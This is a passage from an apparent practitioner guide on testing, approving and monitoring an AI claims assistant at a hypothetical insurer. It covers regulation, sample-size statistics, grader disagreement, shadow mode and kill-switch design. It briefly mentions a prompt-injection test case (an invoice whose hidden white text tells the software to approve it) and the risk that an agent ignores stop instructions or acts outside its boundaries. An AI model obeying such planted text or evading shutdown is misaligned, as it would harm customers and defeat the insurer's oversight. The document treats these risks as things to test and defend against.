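Even so, a bank could sensibly apply much of SR 26-2 to generative AI. Two of its ideas, for example, don't depend on the kind of model. The guidance treats use beyond a model's original purpose as an extra risk that calls for further analysis. And if a bank urgently needs to use a model before it has finished checking it, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

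### What the FCA found in October 2026

British firms have no special AI rulebook either, but they have binding duties. The most important for the invented insurer is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It applies equally to automated and human decisions, according to *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), a guide for insurers by the law firm TLT. The head of claims could not answer a complaint by saying that the assistant made the decision.

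On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in firms' use of AI. The document has 20 brief case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA document covers tools that staff use to support their own decisions, so it is relevant even to a firm that keeps its system at T0.

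The National Law Review reported that at firms that deployed AI before setting up governance, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged, and that adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a proposed use, which left gaps in their records. Such a firm may be unable to show later what it knew at launch. By contrast, one firm set up an independent ethics panel that reviewed proposed uses before deployment, according to The Paypers.

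The FCA also warned firms against relying too heavily on human review. Manual checks can create false comfort while problems with the model or its governance remain, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). In the loss formula, a firm that relies too heavily on these checks is mistakenly assuming a high value for c. According to Mondaq's (2026) summary of the FCA's view, if people have to keep stepping in to prevent bad outcomes, a firm should consider changing the model or how it is used.

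Suppliers' promises need the same caution. The FCA found that some firms relied on them without testing or challenging them. The Legal 500 reported that, in the FCA's survey with the Bank of England, 81% of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for the outside systems they rated highly material. A supplier can describe what its product usually does, but it may not know how the product handles a particular insurer's policies. The insurer should therefore set its 1% limit for its own claims rather than accept the supplier's advertised figure.

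### Why the sponsor should not be the approver

If the head of claims also decides whether the test results are good enough, a borderline result will probably pass. Deciding whether a doubtful denial by the assistant counts as an error takes judgment, and someone who has spent a year on the project will tend to decide that it doesn't.

SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge" by objective experts and warns about conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who check them. The challengers need the expertise to understand the model, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get changes made. An employee who reports to the head of claims might have the expertise but lacks the independence. An outside consultant might have both but not enough standing to be heeded.

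A separate approver does not relieve the head of claims of responsibility. The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage, while the board sets the firm's appetite for risk and functions such as compliance have the authority to intervene, according to Mondaq. The insurer could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves |
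|---|---|---|
| The ceiling on authority and the £60,000 limit | Head of claims | Board |
| What counts as an error, and as a severe one | Claims and complaints teams | Chief risk officer |
| Moving to the next step | Head of claims | Chief risk officer |
| Changing a limit after a failed test | Head of claims | Board, on the chief risk officer's advice |
| Stopping the system | Anyone who sees a problem | Head of claims, chief risk officer or duty manager, acting alone |

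Two people must approve any increase in the system's authority, but one person can stop the system. The complaints team helps define what counts as an error because it will hear from customers. The chief risk officer must have no incentives tied to the launch, since a bonus for completing the firm's AI programme would give the approver the same interest in launching as the sponsor.

Independent approval has its own bias toward delay. A risk officer may be blamed for a bad launch but is unlikely to be blamed for holding back a good system, and so has a reason to keep asking for more tests. Written limits also help here, because once the assistant meets all of them, the risk officer must either approve the next step within, say, two weeks or give the board a written reason for refusing. The head of claims can then dispute that reason before the board, which answers for both the backlog and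 the wrong denials.

A small broker with no risk officer could ask a non-executive director or an outside specialist to approve each step, provided that person sees the individual errors as well as the sponsor's summary. For the insurer's assistant, two pages showing each limit beside its test result and listing every severe error would be more useful than a document like the 972-page memo that TSB's directors received.

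## Testing before customers are affected

The insurer now has a definition of an error, a limit of 1% and a chief risk officer who will decide whether the assistant meets it. Before any customer receives a decision from the assistant, staff can test it on old claims, on added claims that are hard or rare, on the same claims several times, and finally on live claims alongside the handlers. The tests that take less work come first, because an assistant that misreads old claims is not worth a month of testing on live ones.

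### Past claims

Staff draw a random sample from all the claims that arrived over the past year and give the assistant each file as it stood just before a handler decided the claim. This can reveal ordinary faults, such as misread dates, wrong arithmetic and misunderstood exclusions, at no risk to customers. Sampling only from appealed claims, which are more contentious than usual, or only from claims with complete paperwork, which are easier than usual, would give the wrong error rate.

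The old decisions are an unreliable standard for scoring the assistant, because a wrong denial that nobody appealed looks correct in the records. Scoring against them would penalize the assistant for catching a handler's mistake and reward it for repeating one. Experienced handlers therefore need to decide each sampled claim again, without seeing the old decision or the assistant's.

The test should cover the whole job, including finding the right policy wording. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) introduced a banking-support test in which an AI agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules and then change the customer's records correctly. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the best published models completed about 25% of the tasks on a single attempt, and only about 40% when they were given the key documents at the start. Newer models may do better, but the insurer can still test its own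 assistant with and without the relevant wording supplied. The search needs work if the assistant does much better with the wording, and its judgement is the problem if it still fails.

Staff should check what the assistant did as well as what it wrote. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 507 invented business tasks, including car insurance claims, and graded them mainly on the state of the company's records afterwards. In many failed attempts, the agent made valid changes and showed no visible fault, but didn't complete the task. An insurer that read only the assistant's letters would miss the failure if the assistant told a customer "your claim is approved" but left the claim open.

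An assistant can also score highly because it already had access to the answers. Language models are trained on text that may include public test sets. An insurer's own files are private, but the supplier may have tuned its product on claims the insurer shared during a sales trial. The insurer may also have loaded old decisions into the library the assistant searches, so the assistant can look up the outcome of a test claim.

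The safest claims to test with are those that arrived after the supplier last trained the model, with their outcomes removed from the library. Staff can also compare scores on older and newer claims. If the assistant gets 99% of the older claims right and 95% of the newer ones, it may have memorised the older outcomes, although the newer claims could just be harder. Changing a decisive fact in an old claim is a more direct check, because an assistant that has memorised the outcome may still give the old answer.

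Even a perfect set of past claims can't show how the assistant will handle a product the insurer launches next spring or a kind of fraud that nobody has tried yet.

### Graders who disagree

These tests depend on knowing the right answer. In *InsClaimBench*, two pairs of claims experts judged the same files independently, without seeing the reference answers. Within each pair, the experts agreed on about 91% of their true-or-false judgements. Most of the judgements concerned individual policy rules, and a disagreement about one rule would not necessarily change the payment. Still, graders who differ on 9% of judgements will struggle to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one.

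Grading mistakes distort the measured error rate more as the assistant improves. Suppose ten of 1,000 decisions are wrong. A grader who catches eight of them but also marks 2% of the 990 correct decisions as wrong will report about 28 errors. The assistant meets its 1% limit, but its error rate appears to be about 2.8%. A lenient grader who misses half the errors can make a true error rate of 2% look like 1%.

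High raw agreement between graders doesn't mean they flag the same errors. Two graders who each pass 99% of decisions at random would agree about 98% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²). Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance agreement. It is 0 when graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The two pairs of graders in *InsClaimBench* scored 0.82 and 0.81, which is good, though graders would probably agree less on real claims.

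At the insurer, two handlers grade each decision separately, and a third resolves any disagreement. Some claims will remain debatable, so the chief risk officer asks for two error rates, one counting every debatable decision as an error and one counting none. If the assistant passes only when debatable decisions aren't counted as errors, the test hasn't shown whether it is reliable enough.

Mistakes in the answer key can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a well-known customer-service test in which earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they removed those tasks, the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly. Staff should check the answer key before attributing an error to the assistant.

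### Language models as graders

Handlers' time is expensive, so suppliers often suggest using a second language model to grade the first. It can read thousands of decisions overnight, but it can give a different verdict when it grades the same decision again. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model that judged 82 items twice gave the same verdict on 71 of them, or 87%. A specialised decision model was more consistent: on one set of answers, it changed its verdict on only about 3% of items across five passes, all of them items it had rated close to 50–50. But a consistent grader can still be wrong. If it misinterprets an exclusion in the same way as the assistant, it will mark the assistant's mistakes as correct every time.

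A model may also be more reliable when it approves a statement than when it flags one, or the other way round. Li and colleagues used two language models to check whether a simulated customer in their tests had invented facts. Two people reviewed 120 of the verdicts and mostly agreed when the models had judged a statement sound, but agreed much less often when the models had judged it unsupported. The opposite pattern would be worse for the insurer, because a grader that misses errors lets a bad assistant pass the test, while one that flags too many wastes handlers' time.

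Some insurance tests keep people involved for this reason. *INSEva* (2025), a Chinese set of insurance questions, compared its automatic scores with human ratings before relying on them. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025) describes another test that sent a question to two experts whenever automatic scoring was wrong more than 5% of the time. That threshold is too loose for an insurer with a 1% limit. The insurer could use a model to sort decisions for review, but handlers should grade everything the model flags and a random share of what it passes.

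### How many claims a test needs

The assistant's first trial found no errors in 100 claims. To see what such a result is worth, call the true error rate p. The chance that one randomly chosen claim comes out right is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent claims all come out right is (1 − p)^n. The higher the true error rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the error rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

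(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, the upper bound on p is roughly 3/n.

| Claims tested, with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong decisions a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 149 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

So the original trial did not rule out almost 300 wrong decisions a month. Doubling it to 200 claims would still not have been enough to show an error rate below 1%, which takes 299 claims handled without an error. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. A small lender that makes 20 decisions a month would need 15 months to collect 299. If it can't wait that long, it can't justify giving the system the authority that such a result would support, however good the system may be.

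The same reasoning applies when a test finds a few errors. Three errors in 500 claims is an observed rate of 0.6%, which seems to meet the limit. But an assistant with a true error rate of about 1.5% would have a 5% chance of making three or fewer errors in 500 claims, so the upper bound is about 1.5% and the assistant has not passed.

Good systems will often fail a test that requires a perfect score. The table shows how large a test must be to establish an error rate below 1%, for different numbers of allowed errors.

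| Errors allowed | Claims needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 98% |

In every row, an assistant with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing, but the larger tests are much less likely to fail a good assistant. The insurer chooses 1,049 claims and a maximum of five errors, and records both numbers before testing starts. At 15 minutes a claim, one grader would need about 260 hours, or roughly seven weeks of full-time work.

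The result applies to claims as a whole and is less precise for denials alone. If about a tenth of claims end in denial, the 1,049 claims will include roughly 105 denials. Even if all of those denials were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for denials would be almost 3%. The insurer has a separate limit for wrong denials, so it needs to add more denials to the test.

### When a large sample is really a small one

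The formula assumes that claims are independent. Claims often come in groups, such as those from one storm, one repair shop or one block of flats, and an assistant that gets one wrong may get the rest wrong too. If each group has m claims and their results have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, that is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the insurer needs 2.8 times as many claims to learn the same amount, or roughly 840 instead of 299.

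This also affects published tests. The *InsClaimBench* researchers made its 3,780 claim files by changing facts in 375 base cases, so each base case has a family of about ten files. At the same correlation, the 3,780 files would be equivalent to only about 1,350 independent ones. When the researchers compared two sets of generated files, they allowed for this by keeping each family together in their calculations.

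Running the same claim many times doesn't enlarge the sample either. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated an agent that attempts 20 tasks 20 times each. The agent succeeded in 48% of the 400 attempts. Treating the attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error (the likely size of the sampling error) of 2.5 percentage points. The correct count of 20 tasks gave 7.3 points, almost three times as much.

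In their formula, the variance of the average is (T + W/N) ÷ M, where M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs of each task, T is how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and W is the random variation between runs of one task. Extra runs shrink only W/N. If the insurer tests only 20 claims, it will still know little about other claims, even if it runs each of the 20 a thousand times.

Retaking the test can also produce a misleading pass. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a 299-claim test with no errors. If the supplier submits ten slightly different versions with that same error rate, each tested on fresh claims, the chance that at least one passes is 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Reusing the same claims is worse, since the supplier can correct each known mistake without fixing its cause. The insurer should keep a set of claims that the project team never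 sees and use it once. It also has to decide the number of claims in advance, because checking the score every day and stopping when it is good requires a stricter calculation.

No formula can make up for an unrepresentative sample. Testing a system on claims from June gives little evidence of how it will handle burst pipes in January. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording the exact software, data and settings behind each result, and stating how the test conditions differed from real use. If the supplier replaces the model a week after the test, the results from the 1,049 claims are for a system the insurer no longer has.

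### Hard and rare claims

A random sample also contains few of the claims most likely to cause trouble. If 2% of the insurer's claims came from sublet flats, a sample of 1,049 would include about 21 of them. To collect 299 at random, the insurer would have to grade almost 15,000 claims. Searching the records for claims from sublet flats and adding them to the sample would take much less work.

A good average can hide a bad result for one group of customers. Suppose the assistant makes nine errors in 1,000 claims, an observed error rate of 0.9%. If four of those errors are among 980 ordinary claims and five are among 20 claims from sublet flats, the error rates for the two groups are 0.4% and 25% respectively.

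Published results also vary by type of work. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, succeeded in 69% of attempts at Li and colleagues' retail tasks but only 8% of attempts at their car insurance tasks. In *InsClaimBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered most questions about policy rules correctly, but on property claims it was wrong 44% of the time about one rule, whether the contract excludes an expense. An insurer whose policies contain many exclusions would learn more from that figure than from the overall score.

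Improvements can also be uneven. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on business tasks. Its success rate on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but the measured rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those falls were probably due to chance. Even so, the insurer should compare results for each type of claim after an update, because some customers could get worse service even if the average improves.

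Hsu and colleagues list situations that a balanced test should include: tasks near the edge of the system's authority, contradictory or outdated data, failed connections, hostile instructions hidden in documents, and cases where the system ought to stop. For the insurer, these could be:

- a claim for £501, just above the most the assistant may ever pay without approval
- a repair invoice with small white text telling the software to approve it
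- a receipt dated after the customer reported the loss
- a claim that arrives while the policy database is unavailable
- two similar claims that differ in a single fact, such as whether a tenant was living in the flat

The paired claims are especially useful because the insurer knows exactly what should change. *InsClaimBench* used thousands of such pairs. Even when a model correctly judged every changed rule and correctly calculated the original payment, it got the new payment wrong 9% to 19% of the time, depending on the model. The insurer could miss this failure if it tested only whether the assistant noticed the new fact.

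Tests should also vary the customers' wording. Rabanser and colleagues rephrased each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Many of the models they tested were sensitive to the wording, although most handled simulated technical faults well. A customer who writes "the phone fell in the bath" should receive the same decision as one who writes "accidental liquid damage to handset".

The insurer can't use the raw error rate on this enlarged set as its estimate for real claims. Suppose staff test 700 ordinary claims and find two errors, then test 300 from sublet flats and find 24. The combined error rate is 2.6%, but claims from sublet flats make up 30% of the test and only 2% of real claims. Weighting each group by its real share gives about 0.4% (0.98 × 0.29% + 0.02 × 8%). Both the 0.4% and the 8% matter, because the assistant may be good enough for ordinary claims even if the insurer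 sends every claim from a sublet flat to a handler.

Test cases designed to be hard can find only the problems that somebody thought of. Experienced handlers, complaints staff and fraud investigators will each think of different ones, so the insurer should ask all of them. Even if the assistant passes every case, it may still have problems that none of them thought of.

### Running the same claim again

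A language model can answer the same claim differently each time, partly because it normally picks its words with some randomness. Setting its "temperature" to zero removes that randomness, so the model always picks the most likely next word. But providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change how the computer rounds its calculations. When two words are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

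Small inconsistencies accumulate over repeated runs. If each run is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that eight runs are all right is only 66% (0.95^8). *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real runs are seldom that independent. An assistant will usually get an easy claim right every time, but it may repeat the same error on every run if it misreads a clause.

Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times, which shows how much a model's success rate on single attempts can differ from the share of tasks it completes every time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times, because its failures were concentrated on the other tasks. If every task had carried the same independent chance of success, it would have completed hardly any of them all 20 times. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only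 nine points behind on single attempts, at 57.4%, but completed just 17.6% of tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries but only 11% every time. A demonstration of one successful attempt could make any of these models look dependable.

Evidence from financial tasks is more mixed. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) asked AI agents to analyse the same simulated data three times and decide whether investment returns were predictable. On 20 samples with no real pattern, three leading models reached the same conclusion in all three runs 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 45% for Qwen3-32B, a weaker model. Twenty samples are too few to rank the leading models reliably, but all of them sometimes reached different conclusions from the same data.

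For *LLM Output Drift* (2025), IBM researchers Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models 16 times each on tasks such as answering questions about banks' annual reports. At a temperature of zero, two small models produced identical text every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5% of runs. The researchers rate the small models as suitable for all regulated tasks, but their evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Sixteen runs is also a small sample. A model that departed from its usual answer one time in six would still have about a 5% chance of producing 16 matching runs.

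Their measure was very strict about wording, since a single changed character could make two answers count as different. For a claim, it matters far more whether the decision, the payment and the reason stay the same. But decisions can change too. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked leading models the same difficult legal questions 20 times each at a temperature of zero, and the models sometimes changed their answer about which side should win. Those models are now old, but a disputed exclusion in an insurance policy is a similar kind of question.

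Models can be much more consistent in some settings. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a study of AI trading agents, ran its model on the researchers' own equipment with software designed to give repeatable results. Identical requests produced identical replies in more than 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart. An insurer that rents a model over the internet usually has less control over how it runs, so it should ask the supplier for similar evidence of consistency and then check it.

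A model's average score can stay nearly the same across runs while its individual answers change. *QuantEval* (2026) found that three models' average scores on financial knowledge and reasoning varied by less than one percentage point over three runs, which could happen even if a model got different questions right each time. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) also compared individual answers. Two runs with identical settings gave almost the same average inflation figure, 0.842 and 0.845 points, but only 53% of the individual inflation figures matched exactly. Such differences could affect a customer whose claim depends on one answer, even if a risk manager using the average could safely ignore them.

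Testing for consistency also doesn't show whether a model's answers are correct. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes an experiment with 32 real credit applications in which two set-ups achieved respectable overall scores while giving almost every applicant the same answer. In genetics, *When Stability Fails* (2026) similarly found that models could give stable answers that differed from the statistical reference. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Under their measure, a model that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent on that task.

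To find out what kind of errors the assistant makes, the insurer can run 200 varied claims eight times each and sort them into those the assistant always gets right, those it always gets wrong and those where the answer changes. Rerunning a claim can't help when the assistant is always wrong about it, so the insurer has to correct the cause or exclude that type of claim. Inconsistent answers are easier to handle. If each run were independently right 95% of the time, taking the majority of three answers would raise accuracy to 99.3%. The insurer can also send a claim to a handler when the runs disagree.

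If the assistant decides each claim only once, a customer picked at random has the same 5% chance of a wrong decision whether it makes random errors or always gets the same 5% of claims wrong. But with random errors, two people with the same loss could receive different decisions. When one of them complains, the insurer may run the claim again, get a different decision and be unable to explain the first.

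### Shadow mode

Shadow mode shows how the assistant handles current claims, which a test on old claims can't do. The assistant decides live claims while handlers continue as usual, and its answers affect nobody. The insurer stores the answers where handlers can't see them, because they might influence the handlers' decisions. This test can reveal faults that a tidy set of old files would miss, such as those caused by blurred photographs, slow connections, missing documents or a sudden rush of claims after a storm.

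Staff should give the assistant the file as it stood when the claim reached the point of decision. If a handler phones the customer on Tuesday and writes "tenant moved out in March" in the file, an assistant that reads the file on Wednesday has information it wouldn't have had on its own. Staff should also record when the assistant would have asked the customer for more information.

After a month, the insurer has 10,000 pairs of decisions, and the assistant and the handler disagree on 400 of them. Two experienced adjudicators review each disagreement separately, and a third settles the case if they differ. The adjudicators see both decisions in the same plain format and in random order, without the explanations, since fluent prose could reveal which one came from the assistant. Once they have decided, they read the assistant's explanation, because the insurer also counts a false reason as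 an error.

The adjudicators find that the assistant was right in 320 of the disagreements, the handler in 60 and neither in 20. The assistant so far has 80 known errors in 10,000 claims, or 0.8%, and seems to be within its limit.

The handler and the assistant agreed on 9,600 claims, but both can make the same mistake if they rely on an outdated claims guide, or if the supplier trained the assistant to imitate handlers' past decisions. The adjudicators therefore also review a random 300 of these claims, mixed in with those where they disagreed, and find three (1%) in which both were wrong. At that rate, both would be wrong in about 96 of the 9,600.

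| | Claims | Assistant wrong | Handler wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed, assistant right | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| Disagreed, handler right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Disagreed, both wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Agreed (estimated from 300) | 9,600 | 96 | 96 |
| Total | 10,000 | 176 | 436 |

The assistant's estimated error rate is now 1.8%, more than twice what the disagreements alone suggested. The estimate is rough, since a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.6% could easily produce three errors in 300. That range implies a total of roughly 105 to 325 errors, so the assistant has very probably exceeded the 1% limit.

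The assistant also made far fewer errors than the handlers, whose error rate is 4.4%, so the head of claims could fairly ask the board to reconsider the limit. Someone who assumed the handlers were always right would have missed this, because they would have counted all 400 disagreements as the assistant's mistakes, including the 320 it got right.

For a lender, selective feedback means that adjudicators may never learn who was right about a refused applicant. Experts can still judge whether each decision followed the lender's written policy, but this doesn't test how well the decisions predict repayment.

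Shadow mode can't reveal some faults because the assistant's answers affect nobody. The assistant sends customers no questions, so the test can't show whether they would understand them. It makes no payments, so a fault that causes a claim to be paid twice could remain hidden unless staff test the payment system separately. Dishonest customers have no reason yet to learn which photographs it wrongly accepts. Handlers never see its drafts, so a month in shadow mode can't show whether they would check them carefully or simply sign them.

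## Building the means to stop the system

Some faults will appear only when the assistant's decisions reach customers, so the insurer needs a kill switch before then, even if the assistant has passed every test. Without one, staff could be left searching for a fault while the damage continues, as Knight Capital's were. The switch is also easier to build early, because a month in shadow mode gives the insurer a record of normal behaviour for setting alarms and lets staff practise a stop without delaying customers.

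Hsu made a similar argument in 2024, while still at the OCC. He expected AI, like electronic trading, to first inform people's decisions, then assist people and finally act for them. He said banks should have controls and clear accountability in place before each step, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). By October 2026, US regulators were asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The next month the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. It suggests that banks may write down in advance when they would suspend a system and list the backup arrangements for each use, but it doesn't require them to do either, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

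### The parts of a kill switch

A button alone isn't enough. The insurer also has to decide what would make someone press it and what happens next.

| Part | What the insurer decides |
|---|---|
| Measure | Denials per day and per week, total payments, and errors in a random daily sample |
| Threshold | For example, 50 denials in a day |
| Trigger | Software at the threshold, or the head of claims, chief risk officer or duty manager at any time |
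| Speed | No further decision takes effect after one minute |
| Half-finished claims | Hold unsent letters and check every payment in progress |
| Restart | The head of claims proposes it and the chief risk officer approves it |

The insurer doesn't know straight away which decisions are wrong, so it can't measure the error rate directly, but it can count denials. It denies about a tenth of its claims, or 33 of the 333 it decides on an average day. That number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 (√(333 × 0.1 × 0.9)). A threshold of 50 is three standard deviations above the average and would cause a false alarm about once a year. If a bad update doubled the denial rate, the count would almost certainly pass 50 on the first day.

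A smaller fault could last much longer. Suppose the denial rate rises from 10% to 12%, all the extra denials are wrong, and handlers sign whatever the assistant drafts. An average day would then have 40 denials, and a day would have only about a 6% chance of reaching the 50 that trigger the alarm. The alarm would take 17 days on average, and by then about 115 customers would have received a wrong denial. A weekly total is more sensitive because random daily variation partly cancels out. An alarm at 277 denials a week would have nearly a 60% chance of catching this fault each week, with very few false alarms.

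Neither alarm would go off if an assistant denied the usual number of claims but chose the wrong ones, so handlers also need to re-decide a random sample of claims every day.

The switch should cut off the assistant's access to payments and letters, not just tell it to stop, so that the switch works even if the assistant ignores instructions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in October 2026 that highly autonomous agents may act unpredictably or outside their intended boundaries, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The switch must also freeze any payments the assistant has already queued.

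Some claims will be half-finished when the assistant stops. Handlers can take over claims it has not opened, and unsent decisions can wait for review. If a letter promising £300 has gone out but the money hasn't, the insurer should normally pay, since the customer may already have booked a repair. If the assistant has sent a payment instruction but received no confirmation, staff need to check with the bank before sending it again, or the customer may be paid twice. Staff can follow these steps only if the insurer's records show what stage each claim has reached.

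Restarting the assistant restores its authority, so the same two people who approve any other increase in its authority should approve the restart. They should first know what caused the fault, because if the denial rate returns to normal by itself, the fault may come back just as unexpectedly. A corrected assistant is a new version, so the insurer should test it on fresh claims, including many of the type it got wrong.

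### How long a fault can run

Suppose a faulty update makes the assistant get 10% of its decisions wrong, and every decision takes effect unchecked. The table shows how many decisions could go through before an alarm. It uses the earlier estimate that each escaped error costs £600.

| Time between checks | Decisions before an alarm | Wrong decisions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 14 | 1 | £800 |
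| One day | 333 | 33 | £20,000 |
| One week | 2,333 | 233 | £140,000 |
| One month | 10,000 | 1,000 | £600,000 |

These figures assume that the fault starts just after a check and that the next check finds it. If the fault starts at a random time, the average delay is half as long. If a check misses it, the delay is longer.

The insurer also has to count the time it takes to respond. If the alarm goes to an inbox on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, more than 800 further decisions will go through. A daily check with a weekend delay can therefore allow more harm than a check every two days that stops the assistant automatically.

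Hourly checks are better for faults that software can recognise from a single case, such as a duplicate payment or one above the £500 limit. In a typical hour the assistant decides 14 claims and denies one or two, so an hourly count of denials would reveal only an extreme change. The insurer can leave subtler problems to the daily sample and the weekly total.

### Four ways to stop

A full halt is the simplest response, but it stops the work the assistant was doing correctly. The insurer can build narrower responses too.

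| Response | When it is useful | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Payments are going to the wrong accounts, or nobody understands the fault | Every claim waits for a person |
| Return to human approval | The error rate is rising but the drafts are still useful | Handlers may approve the same mistakes |
| Rollback to an earlier version | The trouble began with an update | The old version may no longer work with other software |
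| Block on one type of case | Errors are confined to, say, sublet flats | The assistant may fail to recognise those claims |

Returning to human approval automatically is a reasonable response for the insurer, because claims keep moving while staff investigate. The FSB asks firms in its final guidance to define specific conditions under which an agent must get human approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). Those conditions should depend on the risk of each use. After a rise in wrong payments, an insurer could require approval for every payment but still let the assistant request missing documents by itself.

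Rollback depends heavily on the supplier. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a forum whose co-chairs come from the Bank of England and the FCA, said that firms may have limited control over suppliers' updates, which often arrive at short notice. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the insurer cannot roll back. It should ask for a guaranteed period of access to the previous version and check that it can switch to it. Even a successful rollback won't help if the problem is a new kind of fraud that the old version would also miss.

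To stop the assistant from deciding one type of claim, the insurer should identify those claims using information from outside the assistant where it can. If the assistant misses that a flat is sublet, it may wrongly deny the claim and also fail to send it to a handler. It would be safer to rely on a question on the claim form, though some customers will answer it wrongly.

### Who takes over the work

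After a full halt, the insurer still has 10,000 claims a month to decide. If each claim takes a handler 20 minutes, the work takes about 3,300 hours a month. A full-time handler might spend 140 hours a month on claims after holidays, training and meetings, so the insurer needs about 24 handlers.

If the insurer has kept only six claims handlers, they can decide about 2,500 claims a month, so stopping the assistant would leave about 7,500 customers without a decision after the first month. An insurer that has dismissed all its handlers can stop the assistant only by stopping its claims service. The head of claims would then have a strong reason to keep a faulty assistant running, and might be right to do so if the alternative was to leave every customer waiting.

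Handlers may also become slower if they rarely decide a claim from scratch. If each claim took 30 minutes, the insurer would need about 36 handlers. It can protect their skills by having them decide a share of ordinary claims without the assistant, which would also let it keep comparing handlers with the assistant.

The insurer can have backup capacity without keeping 24 handlers mostly idle, which would remove much of the saving from automation. It could train staff from other departments, hire an outside claims firm, or use a simple program to pay small claims that have a matching receipt. If it can arrange backup capacity for only 6,000 claims a month, it should let the assistant decide no more than 6,000 until it adds more. Handlers would continue to decide the other 4,000 as part of their regular work.

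Outside help may be scarce when the insurer needs it. If a bad update affects ten insurers that rent the same model, they may all call the same claims firm at once. Seers (2026) reported that the Bank of England is considering a related idea for banks' core systems, in which one bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption. An insurer making such an arrangement should check that its partner doesn't depend on the same supplier.

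### What trading rules already require

Securities firms have had to build such controls for years. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's losses. The rule is meant to systematically limit the financial exposure of brokers who trade directly on an exchange, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010).

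The rule focuses on blocking bad orders before they reach the market. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, have an inappropriate price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control over its financial safeguards. It must also review all its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, explains that this certification is based on periodic testing.

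Unlike Rule 15c3-5, the EU's rules for algorithmic trading mention a kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client behind each order. The UK has kept these requirements.

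RTS 6 also requires controlled deployment, meaning that before a firm puts an algorithm into use, it must set limits on the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of its positions, and the number of venues involved. Separately, once a strategy has repeated a preset number of times, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated employee turns it on again.

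The same regulation requires firms to have another way to manage outstanding orders and to be able to shut a system down without causing disorder in the market. Both the trader in charge and a risk function that does not report to that trader must monitor trading in real time.

### What carries over to claims and lending

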